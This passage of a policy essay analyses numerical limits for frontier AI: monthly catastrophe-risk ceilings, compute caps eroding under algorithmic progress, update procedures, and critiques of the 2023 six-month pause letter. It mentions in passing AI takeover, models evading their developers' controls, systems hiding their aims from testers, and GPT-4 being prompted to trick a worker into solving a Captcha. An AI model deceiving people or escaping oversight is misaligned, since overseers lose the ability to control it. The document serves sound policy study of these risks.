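| 17 months | 1 percent | 40 percent |
| 24 months | 0.71 percent | 51 percent |
| 30 months | 0.57 percent | 59 percent |

The AI Futures Project called its 1 percent figure rough, and a difference of less than a factor of two is small compared with its uncertainty about how hard AI will be to control. But legislators who copied the figure into a law would not know whether they were accepting a total risk of 30 percent or 59 percent. The total also depends on the number of companies, and would be 78 percent over 30 months if two more reached the frontier.

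The 1 percent is an average. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so the maximum for any single month would have to be above 1 percent. But the group also gives "less than 1%" as an example of the limit itself, which is a stricter rule.

### What other industries accept

The 40 percent is the group's guess at what the US could achieve alone, and the group doesn't claim people should find it acceptable. The group would tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. It also points out that 1 percent is high compared with aviation, where the US regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour. That is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

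Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected limits from several other industries.

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
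| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

If an AI takeover would kill everyone, and three companies each had a 1 percent chance of causing one every month, each person would face a 30 percent risk of death a year. That is 3,000 times the level the UK calls unacceptable for a nuclear plant. To meet the British limit, each company would have to keep its risk below about 0.0003 percent a month.

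Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. Copying would still leave AI regulators with a wide range to choose from, because the British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Neither limit covers extinction. The British one could be extended by holding expected deaths constant at 0.1 a year, which for eight billion people means a 1 in 80 billion chance of extinction a year. No assessor could distinguish that from 1 in 80 million. A law with such a ceiling would in practice ban the technology, and its supporters would do better to propose a ban openly.

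Regulators have also looked at risks people already take, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators drew on aviation to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since much of the value of a scientific advance may never appear in a company's revenue.

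Under the British nuclear figures, an operator may not go ahead at all if the risk is above the upper limit. Between the upper and lower limits, it must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The AI Futures Project's 1 percent ceiling resembles this second requirement, because it reflects how far companies could reduce the risk without losing the lead, but it has no equivalent of the upper limit. Someone who would never accept a total risk above 10 percent should conclude from the group's own numbers that the US must not go through this transition alone, however well it regulates.

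A limit also has to match the range of dangers it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. If a drafter replaced the 1 percent ceiling with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, each would have to be below 1 percent, because three limits of 1 percent would triple the total.

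### What the assessors would have to justify

The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the next month at 0.1, 0.8 and 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.3 percent, and the company exceeds the 1 percent ceiling. If the government gives the assessor with the highest estimate a fifth of the weight and the others two-fifths each, the average is 0.96 percent, and the company complies. Even a good argument for the 1 percent ceiling does not justify those weights. The group would apply the same weights to every company, which makes it harder to favour one company but no harder to favour the whole industry.

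It would take a long time to learn from experience which assessor was right. The probability of a year without catastrophe is 89 percent if the true risk is 1 percent a month, and 99 percent if it is 0.1 percent a month. A year without catastrophe is therefore weak evidence for the lower estimate, and a catastrophe would support the higher one too late for anyone to act on it.

Assessors also have to decide which risks to attribute to which company. In the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues describe, a company may argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor is about to release a similar one. If the competitor argues the same, both can behave recklessly and neither counts as responsible for the risk. The AI Futures Project adds that assessors who look only at the near future may overlook theft or copying of a model by rivals. It expects companies to press assessors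 for low estimates, and says existing assessments fall short of what a limit on risk requires. One by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical estimate of risk.

For reasons like these, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. They see advantages in having one. A company that sets its limit beforehand cannot wait to see an estimate before deciding what is acceptable. A regulator can also compare a cyberattack with an epidemic if both risks are estimated in the same unit, such as expected deaths. But a fixed limit gives companies more reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to break a scenario into steps and give each step to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily control the overall estimate.

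Their main recommendation is to use the acceptable level of risk to set capability thresholds, meaning abilities at which a model needs further safeguards. In an invented example, society would accept one additional successful biological attack per century because of AI, and ten groups a year attempt one, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. A model could then raise each group's chance to 0.2 percent without exceeding the limit, because an extra 0.1 percentage points for each of ten groups adds up to 1 percent a year, or one attack per century. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to double a group's chance of success, and evaluators can test how much a model helps people with the relevant tasks. If there were 100 groups, the threshold would fall to a 10 percent increase in each group's chance.

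The uncertain assumption about the number of groups remains, but experts can debate it once and in public, before any company has a finished model waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues would also allow a milder response than prohibition when a model breaches the risk threshold, such as further tests or notice to the regulator. They wrote in 2024 that companies should rely more on risk estimates once the estimates improve. A law that stopped companies at exactly 1 percent would need those better estimates first. The AI Futures Project partly accepts this, since it presents the ceiling as its ideal and expects it to need more preparation than its other proposals.

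### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Even with perfect assessors, a company might not meet the ceiling before a rival caught up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government can promise that both the ceiling and this deadline will be met. Following the AI Futures Project's judgments, he assumes that development takes 18 months at full speed and may take up to 12 months longer. His ceiling on the hazard is 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

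The most capable model at the end of the period would be extremely dangerous without any safety research. Its hazard would be 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe more likely than not within eight days. The calculation then goes:

- 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 ≈ 57, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
- With all compute in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
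- The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.
- 17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57, so research has to be at least 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

If research is less productive than that, no rule can satisfy both promises. Gan assumes the same rate of safety research as in his model of agreements to pause, but nobody has measured that rate.

Reaching 0.57 is not enough to show that the promises are compatible, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the models. Gan found a policy that works at 0.69. Companies put all their compute into safety research for the first year, then follow their original development path a year late. Since their compute has quadrupled by then, they need only an eighth of it for capabilities instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in his full-speed scenario. He leaves open whether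 the promises are compatible between 0.57 and 0.69.

Customers would get no AI services for those 30 months and would lose 13 percent of the services' value over five years. That share is modest only because most of the value comes after development is complete. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, starting with 7.5 months of it would also leave a risk of 8 percent, but customers would lose only about 4 percent of the five-year value. Better evidence about safety research would therefore make it possible to meet the same risk limit with a much smaller loss.

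The ceiling and deadline alone do not ensure such a low risk. Companies that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would create a total risk of 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. His policy does better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. If research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes, and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, his version of the ceiling delays development by 52 months and raises the total risk to 95 percent, because the many added months outweigh the lower risk in each month.

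Gan suggests limiting cumulative hazard instead, which would also repair the AI Futures Project's figure. A budget of 0.17 per company would hold the total risk at 40 percent whether the transition took 17 months or 30. A new competitor would still raise the total unless the existing companies gave up part of their budgets.

Gan also derives how long a pause should last when a company interrupts full-speed development once and then follows the rest of its original path. Risk is lowest with either no pause or one that uses the full lead. In the simplest case, research during the pause lowers the danger of the current model and of all later development by the same proportion, so if the first month of waiting is worthwhile, every later month is too. When a ceiling also applies, the choice is between the shortest pause that satisfies it and the full lead. This result leaves out lost services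 and assumes that everyone knows the size of the lead, so it is a poor reason to use up the last month of an uncertain lead.

Gan reran his scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion. Minimum productivity stayed at 0.57, but the three companies' combined ceiling fell from 4.9 to 0.18 percent a month. A ceiling of 1 percent per company is therefore strict only if the risk is as high as the AI Futures Project fears. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, each company would average about 0.1 percent a month, and the rule would rarely restrict any of them.

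### Compute shares and the nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project would begin with rules that need no estimate of risk. One option is to require the minimum shares of compute described earlier, 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The alternative is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training.

Each rule includes a way to limit evasion. Companies could not train on customer data, because that would let them improve their models by serving customers. They would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so a company that secretly worked on capabilities would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The lag would let the public use a model before the company used it to build a successor. The lag would also be a small burden if AI sped up research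 less than the group fears, because older models would then be almost as useful as new ones.

The group spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and calls them tentative. It describes nine months as a best guess and 70 and 25 percent as examples. It would start the safety share at about 5 percent, low enough to do no harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules worked. Regulators would then adjust the shares as they measured how fast capabilities were growing. The group gives reasons for regulating these quantities and a procedure for correcting the values, but it does not derive the values.

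Gan's model allows a rough check of the AI Futures Project's shares. He assumes that companies normally spend half of their compute on capabilities, that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. In his scenario, cutting the capabilities share to 7.7 percent delays the end of the transition by 12 months. The project's shares leave 5 percent for capabilities, which gives a delay of about 15 months. But the group expects published safety research to advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, and a total of 10 percent gives a delay of about 10 months. Under these assumptions, the shares are about right for a one-year lead. A nine-month lag would use much less of that lead, since Gan finds that delaying development by a year takes a 21-month lag.

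Fixed shares determine how long development takes, but the risk then depends on how well safety research goes, whereas a ceiling sets the monthly risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. A drafter who cannot predict how productive the research will be has to choose between an uncertain risk and an uncertain delay.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that set the threshold for harm far below a takeover. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The wording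 mirrors California laws including SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The same figures have different effects in the two texts. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, so a low harm figure makes them plan for more risks. In Anthropic's draft, the figures restrict what the government may do. An official has to show in advance that the harm is imminent, which is hard even for fifty casualties, a small number compared with a pandemic. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that reporters called these requirements high standards, and that Anthropic would itself be subject to them.

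The two figures imply that one death or serious injury counts as much as $20 million in damage. Drafters could defend that ratio, but news reports on the bill don't mention how either number was chosen.

The draft also gives no probability, and "imminent" could mean 90 percent or 10 percent. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance each month of causing human extinction, which is 80 million expected deaths a month. A judge might reasonably refuse to call that danger imminent, yet could suspend a model that was about to injure 51 people. Regulators of other industries often avoid this problem by setting a separate probability for each level of harm. For example, a law that allowed a 1 percent monthly chance of 50 deaths could allow a 0.05 percent monthly chance of 1,000 deaths, since the expected number of deaths is the same. The AI Futures Project likewise favours several ceilings, for harms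 that range from catastrophe to extinction.

The draft's procedure matters as much as its figures. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to allow a suspension. No other agency could suspend a model. In June the government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks, and the draft would prevent it from doing so again without a judge's approval. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

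The casualty figure fits a biological weapon or a cyberattack better than a loss of control. If terrorists might misuse a model, a court can order the company to withdraw it, and the company can obey. If the model has already evaded its developer's controls, the company may be unable to obey. Under the AI Futures Project's earlier warning sign, it would count as a catastrophe if a chief executive could no longer turn off the company's own data centre, even before anyone had died. Anthropic's draft would still require the government to show that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was imminent.

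## Keeping a number from going out of date

A limit of 10^25 FLOP will have a different effect in ten years than it does today, even if the legislature never amends it, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. A limit of 50 deaths will not go out of date in this way.

### Drift in two directions

A fixed trigger threshold catches more and more ordinary models over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold set at the frontier falls to a tenth of the largest run after about 18 months. Kumar and Manning project that the number of models above the European threshold will almost quadruple in the three years to the end of 2028. By then, regulators would be reading reports about many models that are far behind the frontier.

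As algorithms improve, a company that obeys a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP can still train a better model every year.

Algorithmic progress also affects trigger thresholds, because a small model may acquire the abilities that the threshold was supposed to catch. There is then a reason to raise the threshold, to spare ordinary models, and a reason to lower it, to catch efficient ones. A single number can't do both, which is why the EU's power to exempt or designate individual models is useful. A cap, however, has to come down as algorithms improve, unless the original figure was too strict.

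### How fast a cap erodes

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The time in which a cap loses a factor of ten is:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

Two estimates of *g* appeared in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. An older estimate, which the MIRI draft agreement also uses, is 3. The last column of the table shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match a model trained two years later with 10^24 FLOP.

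| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate | Time to lose a factor of ten | Equivalent of 10^24 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Earlier work on models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

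If algorithmic efficiency improved 16-fold a year, MIRI's cap would permit the equivalent of today's 10^27 FLOP after two and a half years instead of six.

### Why the estimates disagree

The threefold estimate covers only the main training run, not improvements in post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two others, one of them a guess by Amodei, and all three are roughly three- or fourfold a year.

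Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, began by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute in this way:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods. Finding *k* required models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Enough data was available for only three families of Meta's Llama models, 12 models in all. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

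That result is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 models give a *k* of 0.20 and a fourfold gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower *k* means that extra compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. The full range runs from no gain, where a cap would never weaken, to a 50-fold gain, where it would weaken tenfold in seven months.

MIRI's method does not need *k*. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author found the models that had reached it with the least training compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. As a check, the author compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, outperformed the older with about a tenth of the training compute. But the yearly gain for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold.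 After considering other evidence, the author estimates a gain of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, so the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models reason for longer when people use them, which replaces some training compute with compute that the analysis doesn't include.

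The two groups also disagree about whether to include distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model. Ho and colleagues left them out because part of the compute behind them went into the stronger model. MIRI's author included them because the question was how quickly other developers can match a capability that already exists, and in practice those developers are free to learn from existing models.

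For a cap, each approach is right over a different range. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using the models of 2025, the largest of which exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Developers under the cap could learn from those models, so MIRI's faster rate is the better guide until they match them. Beyond that point there would be nothing stronger to copy, and the slower rate is more plausible. If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, the calculation is:

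- from 10^24 to the equivalent of 10^26 at 16-fold a year: ln 100 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 1.7 years
- from there to the equivalent of 10^27 at 6-fold a year: ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years
- total: about 3 years, or half of what a threefold rate implies

The draft's restrictions on research would keep the number current for longer. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, restricting only research on algorithms would still allow much of the progress that makes the number out of date.

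More data of the same kind may not settle the rate of algorithmic progress. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains that if the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, a statistical model will attribute some of the methods' gains to the chips, and its estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if the best methods come from companies with few chips. A drafter should therefore plan for a range of rates and give more weight to the upper half, because a cap that is too loose is the more dangerous error for anyone who wants a cap.

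### Who changes the figure, and how quickly

LawAI, a research institute, agreed with a Californian expert group that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and need updating. The table compares ways to update them.

| Method | Who decides | On what evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review (California's SB 53) | The Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | Technical developments, research and outside standards | First report due by 1 January 2027, then the time it takes to pass a law |
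| Delegated act (EU AI Act, Article 51) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state of the art, including better algorithms and chips | Drafting, then three to six months for objections |
| Yearly adjustment (House ban bill) | The secretary of a new AI department | No published test | Up to a year, once the department exists |
| Automatic index | Nobody, once the drafter has chosen a formula | A published statistic | Until the next publication |
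| Expiry date | The legislature, which has to vote again | Whatever it asks for | The length of the term |
| Limit on growth | Nobody, once the drafter has chosen a rate | None after adoption | None |

Delay in updating a cap makes it less strict. If *g* is the factor gained each year and *d* years pass between the evidence and the new figure, the cap loosens by a factor of *g*^*d*. At a sixfold yearly gain, the EU's six months for objections would loosen a cap by a factor of 2.4, and a yearly review followed by a year of legislation would loosen it by a factor of 36. A slow procedure is acceptable in California because SB 53 only triggers disclosure and planning duties, but the same procedure would be useless for a ban.

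The House ban bill gives one official, the secretary, the most freedom to adjust its number each year. In their published summary, Sanders and Casar promise a board of independent experts to advise the new department, but they do not mention the yearly adjustment or give a test for it. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the same number determines which systems count as advanced, the secretary will decide every year who needs approval. The permanent ban on superintelligence is less likely to go out of date, since the sponsors define superintelligence by what a system can do.

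The U.S. Senate bill for a federal testing programme, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, is more cautious because Congress would have to approve any new definition the responsible secretary proposes by rule. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the secretary would also have 360 days to send Congress a recommendation for federal oversight that draws on the programme's data. Legislators would then have better evidence than most legislators do, but they could still take years to act on it.

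No government appears to have revised a compute threshold that was already in force, so all of these revision clauses are untested. The EU's threshold is still 10^25, and President Trump revoked Biden's order before anyone had changed its threshold of 10^26. California's first review has not led to a new figure. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the House bill and its Senate companion are still in committee. The European Commission did raise its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23, but between a draft and the final guidelines.

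### Formulas instead of officials

Automatic indexing works well when there is a reliable statistic to tie the number to. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million training-cost threshold for inflation every year, with no need for a committee. A trigger threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would also update automatically.

Indexing a cap is harder because it requires *g*. Suppose a law lowers a cap sixfold every year but the true gain is 16-fold. The cap still loosens by a factor of 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7 a year. It becomes ten times looser in 2.3 years, instead of 0.8 years with no adjustment, so the adjustment helps a lot even though its rate is wrong. If the true gain is only threefold, the cap becomes twice as strict each year for no reason.

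Inspection also limits how far a cap can usefully fall. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls sixfold a year would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 2.6 years. The largest set of chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can perform that many operations in about a week. Lowering the number can therefore keep a cap effective for a few years, but not for the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last. After those first few years, the agreement would depend on its restrictions on research.

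A drafter can also limit how fast training compute grows instead of setting a fixed cap on it. A 2023 proposal would have allowed growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 1.6 (10^0.2) a year, or tenfold in five years. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier, training compute would grow more than 1,800-fold in the same time.

The growth limit appeals to people who want AI to develop slowly rather than stop, and it never suddenly makes the next model illegal. But it restrains only compute, not improvements in algorithms. With a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, the compute-equivalent of the best model would still grow 1.6 × 6 = 9.6-fold a year, compared with 27-fold without the limit. To hold that growth to 1.6-fold, the permitted compute would have to fall by a factor of almost four each year. A growth limit also needs a starting level, so the drafter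 still has to justify an absolute number.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the figure, but a power to revise it does not. As with the end date of a pause, the drafter has to choose what happens if legislators fail to agree on a new one. Regulators lose only some reports when a trigger threshold lapses, but a company can start a prohibited training run as soon as a cap lapses. To avoid that danger and still force a review, the drafter can have a stricter figure take effect when the old one expires.

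### Pressure to loosen the limit

Some advocates of strict limits would rather make revision difficult, because every review gives companies a chance to lobby, and companies have more at stake in the figure than ordinary voters do. A secretary under a president who opposes AI regulation could raise the House bill's threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 without a vote in Congress. In Kumar and Manning's median projection for the end of 2026, that would reduce the number of covered models from 77 to 2.

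This objection is strong when the number is a trigger threshold. If nobody revises a trigger, it covers more models every year, so companies that want fewer duties have to persuade someone to change it. A slow procedure makes that harder.

The objection mostly fails for a cap, because a cap that nobody revises becomes looser every year. A company that wants a looser cap only has to prevent a decision, and a procedure with many vetoes would help it do that. Scher and colleagues would require only a few governments to approve changes, so that the parties can respond quickly. But if either the United States or China refuses to lower the cap, it will keep getting looser.

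Drafters can reduce this problem by making the cap easier to lower than to raise. It could fall by a fixed factor each year unless the responsible body finds that algorithms have improved more slowly than the factor assumes, and raising it could require a vote of the legislature or the consent of every party. If officials delayed, the cap would then stay strict. But a cap that was too low from the start would be hard to correct, which weakens one of the better arguments for choosing a low cap, that governments can raise it later. As a compromise, drafters could let officials exempt particular kinds of harmless models quickly while keeping the general cap hard to raise.

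### Recording the reason with the number

Officials can tell whether a figure is out of date only if they know the reason for it. The EU gave two reasons for choosing 10^25 FLOP that can be rechecked. The threshold captured the most advanced models, and training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. At the speed assumed at the start, such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours. If renting an H100 costs €2 an hour, the run costs about €14 million, and it will cost less than €10 million once the price falls below about €1.40. Dozens of models are already above the threshold, which also weakens the claim that it singles out the most advanced ones, so both reasons now favour a higher figure.

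California's reviewers have less guidance, because SB 53 gives no reason for 10^26. If they adopt Senator Wiener's earlier argument that developers had tested the models below that level and found them safe, they should raise the threshold as larger models pass the same tests, and lower it if a smaller model proves dangerous. If they assume instead that the legislature wanted to cover a handful of leading companies, they should check how many companies the threshold covers. These two readings could lead them to move the threshold in opposite directions.

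A record for a cap should also state the assumed rate of algorithmic progress and an observation that would contradict it. For example, if a drafter assumes that training efficiency triples each year, nobody should be able to match DeepSeek-V3 with a tenth of its training compute until about 2.1 years after its release. If someone does it in one year, efficiency has grown tenfold in that year, and the cap needs to fall by a factor of ten each year instead of three.

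A MIRI author published a forecast of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored nearly 66 on the index in September 2025. The author expected that a year later someone would reach 65 with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80 percent chance that the figure would be between 1.9 × 10^22 and 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That range is honest, but it spans a factor of 100, so almost any result would fit it. A law would need to state the figure within that range at which officials must lower the cap.

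## Answering critics who accept the risk but reject the number

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems "for at least 6 months". Many critics of that figure were as worried about AI as the people who signed. But their reasons for rejecting it conflicted, so a reply that satisfies one critic can strengthen another's objection.

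### What the institute said about six months

The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause by all the important developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile start work on regulators, tracking large computing clusters, certification, liability and research funding.

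The full text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, gives no reason for choosing six months over three or twelve, but it does give one for acting at that moment. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of their compute. The institute replied that this point had come.

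The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) adds some reasoning about the pause's length. The institute hoped competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. It conceded that wider governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but expected a pause to direct political will towards that work. It also claimed six months was too short for rivals to catch up, but did not estimate how long they would need.

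The institute thought a six-month pause was short enough to keep rivals from catching up, but admitted it was too short for the necessary work. Six months is therefore defensible as time for companies to start cooperating, but not as time to make advanced AI safe.

The institute also left out a compute figure. It suggested training compute as a measure of how powerful a system is, and wrote that a pause could apply above "some threshold". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so its competitors could not have known exactly which of their training runs the pause covered.

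The early reactions in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* were mostly sceptical. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained that the moratorium contained "no literal proposals". Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, doubted that there was a single plug to pull. The linguist Emily Bender thought the institute had exaggerated what AI could do. Evidence about the risk is the right reply to Bender, but it does not answer Levie's or Prabhakar's objections.

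Business Insider reported 1,125 early signatories to the letter. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed but no developer had paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies and said he had not expected them to stop working towards more powerful models.

### Too arbitrary, too short or only a symbol

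Some readers objected that six months seemed arbitrary, and that the institute had not explained what GPT-4 could do that made a pause urgent. They were right that the letter gave no reasoning for that length. The institute could reply that companies need some months to negotiate shared protocols, and that five or seven would work about as well. But to explain why the pause should last months and not years, it would have needed to list the tasks and estimate how long each would take. The institute also admitted that the work would take longer than six months, which counts against that number.

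Unlike those who feared a pause, Yudkowsky (2023) objected in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the institute was "asking for too little to solve it". He thought six months would be better than nothing, but for that reason he refused to sign the institute's open letter. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs with no end date. He ends by arguing that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserve an honest account of what preventing it would take. In his view, that includes nuclear powers accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

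Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, also thought the letter did not go far enough, and preferred Yudkowsky's article. But he signed the letter because he considered it a step in the right direction. Both men accepted the danger and thought six months was too short, and they disagreed only about whether asking for too little helps.

A modest request could make the next one easier, or it could use up political will and leave the public thinking the problem is small. More evidence of danger cannot show which would happen, but the history of earlier agreements might, if it shows how often weak limits led to strong ones. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against anyone who presents six months as enough, but the institute had conceded within days that it was not. His own proposal also needs a much stronger justification than the institute's, since he would risk a war to enforce it.

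Mowshowitz agreed that six months would achieve little directly, but supported the letter anyway. During the pause, a developer would stop training its next model but could still gather data, improve its methods and add features to existing products. Afterward, it could train a model almost six months more advanced than the one it had postponed. He therefore expected the pause to slow progress very little, so he thought opponents who predicted great damage were mistaken. He valued the pause as a precedent, because companies would show they could cooperate before cooperation became essential. He thought that anyone who wants coordination later has to start while it still seems too early.

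This is a good defence of a short pause, but it changes what the proposer has to show. If companies had paused, they would have set a precedent for cooperation, but by ignoring the request they may have set a precedent for ignoring similar ones. A proposer who uses this argument also cannot claim that six months would have made anyone much safer, and has no reason to refuse a five-month pause.

### A pause that never ends, or one that comes too early

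According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen treated any temporary pause as if it were permanent. A stronger version of this argument concerns the standard of proof. If an AI system might hide its aims even under close examination, researchers may need more than six months, or even decades, to prove that it is safe. A pause that cannot end without such a proof will continue long after its official end date.

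Some temporary halts have been lifted, and others have become permanent. The institute cited the halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, which scientists lifted after they met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety rules. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered its seven oldest nuclear reactors shut for three months. They never restarted, and that summer parliament voted to close all the others by 2022. The biologists at Asilomar could match their precautions to the danger of each experiment. Nobody had comparable precautions in 2023, or has them now, for an AI system that may be deceiving the people testing it.

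Mowshowitz had a related worry about the institute's proposal that developers build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. He thought this was close to a ban, since no new technology with broad effects on society could meet that standard. He would instead have required certainty that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and a public risk assessment before deployment. Under his version, developers would not have to prove that AI will benefit society, but certainty about containment may be just as hard to obtain.

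He also pointed out that companies would carry out the first six months voluntarily, so no government could prolong them. However, the institute's fallback was a government moratorium, which would have applied if the companies refused. And because the institute wrote "at least" six months without stating what would end the pause, a company could have read the letter as a request for half a year, and a government as a request for a moratorium until someone proved that AI was safe. The objection succeeds against that wording, and to answer it, a drafter has to name a standard that a safe system could meet.

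Dario Amodei's objection was about timing. He had worked on AI risk since 2016, but he and Sam Altman did not sign because it was still early days, according to The Indian Express. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) does not directly explain his decision, but he writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He thought that studying them to learn how to control advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

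The institute had an example of deception from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, which described how people could prompt the model to trick a worker into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. But deception that someone prompts is weak evidence about whether a future model will have harmful aims of its own. A pause in 2023 would also have delayed the models that Amodei now finds so informative. Researchers would have reached each stage up to six months later, without gaining any extra time to study capable models before dangerous ones arrived.

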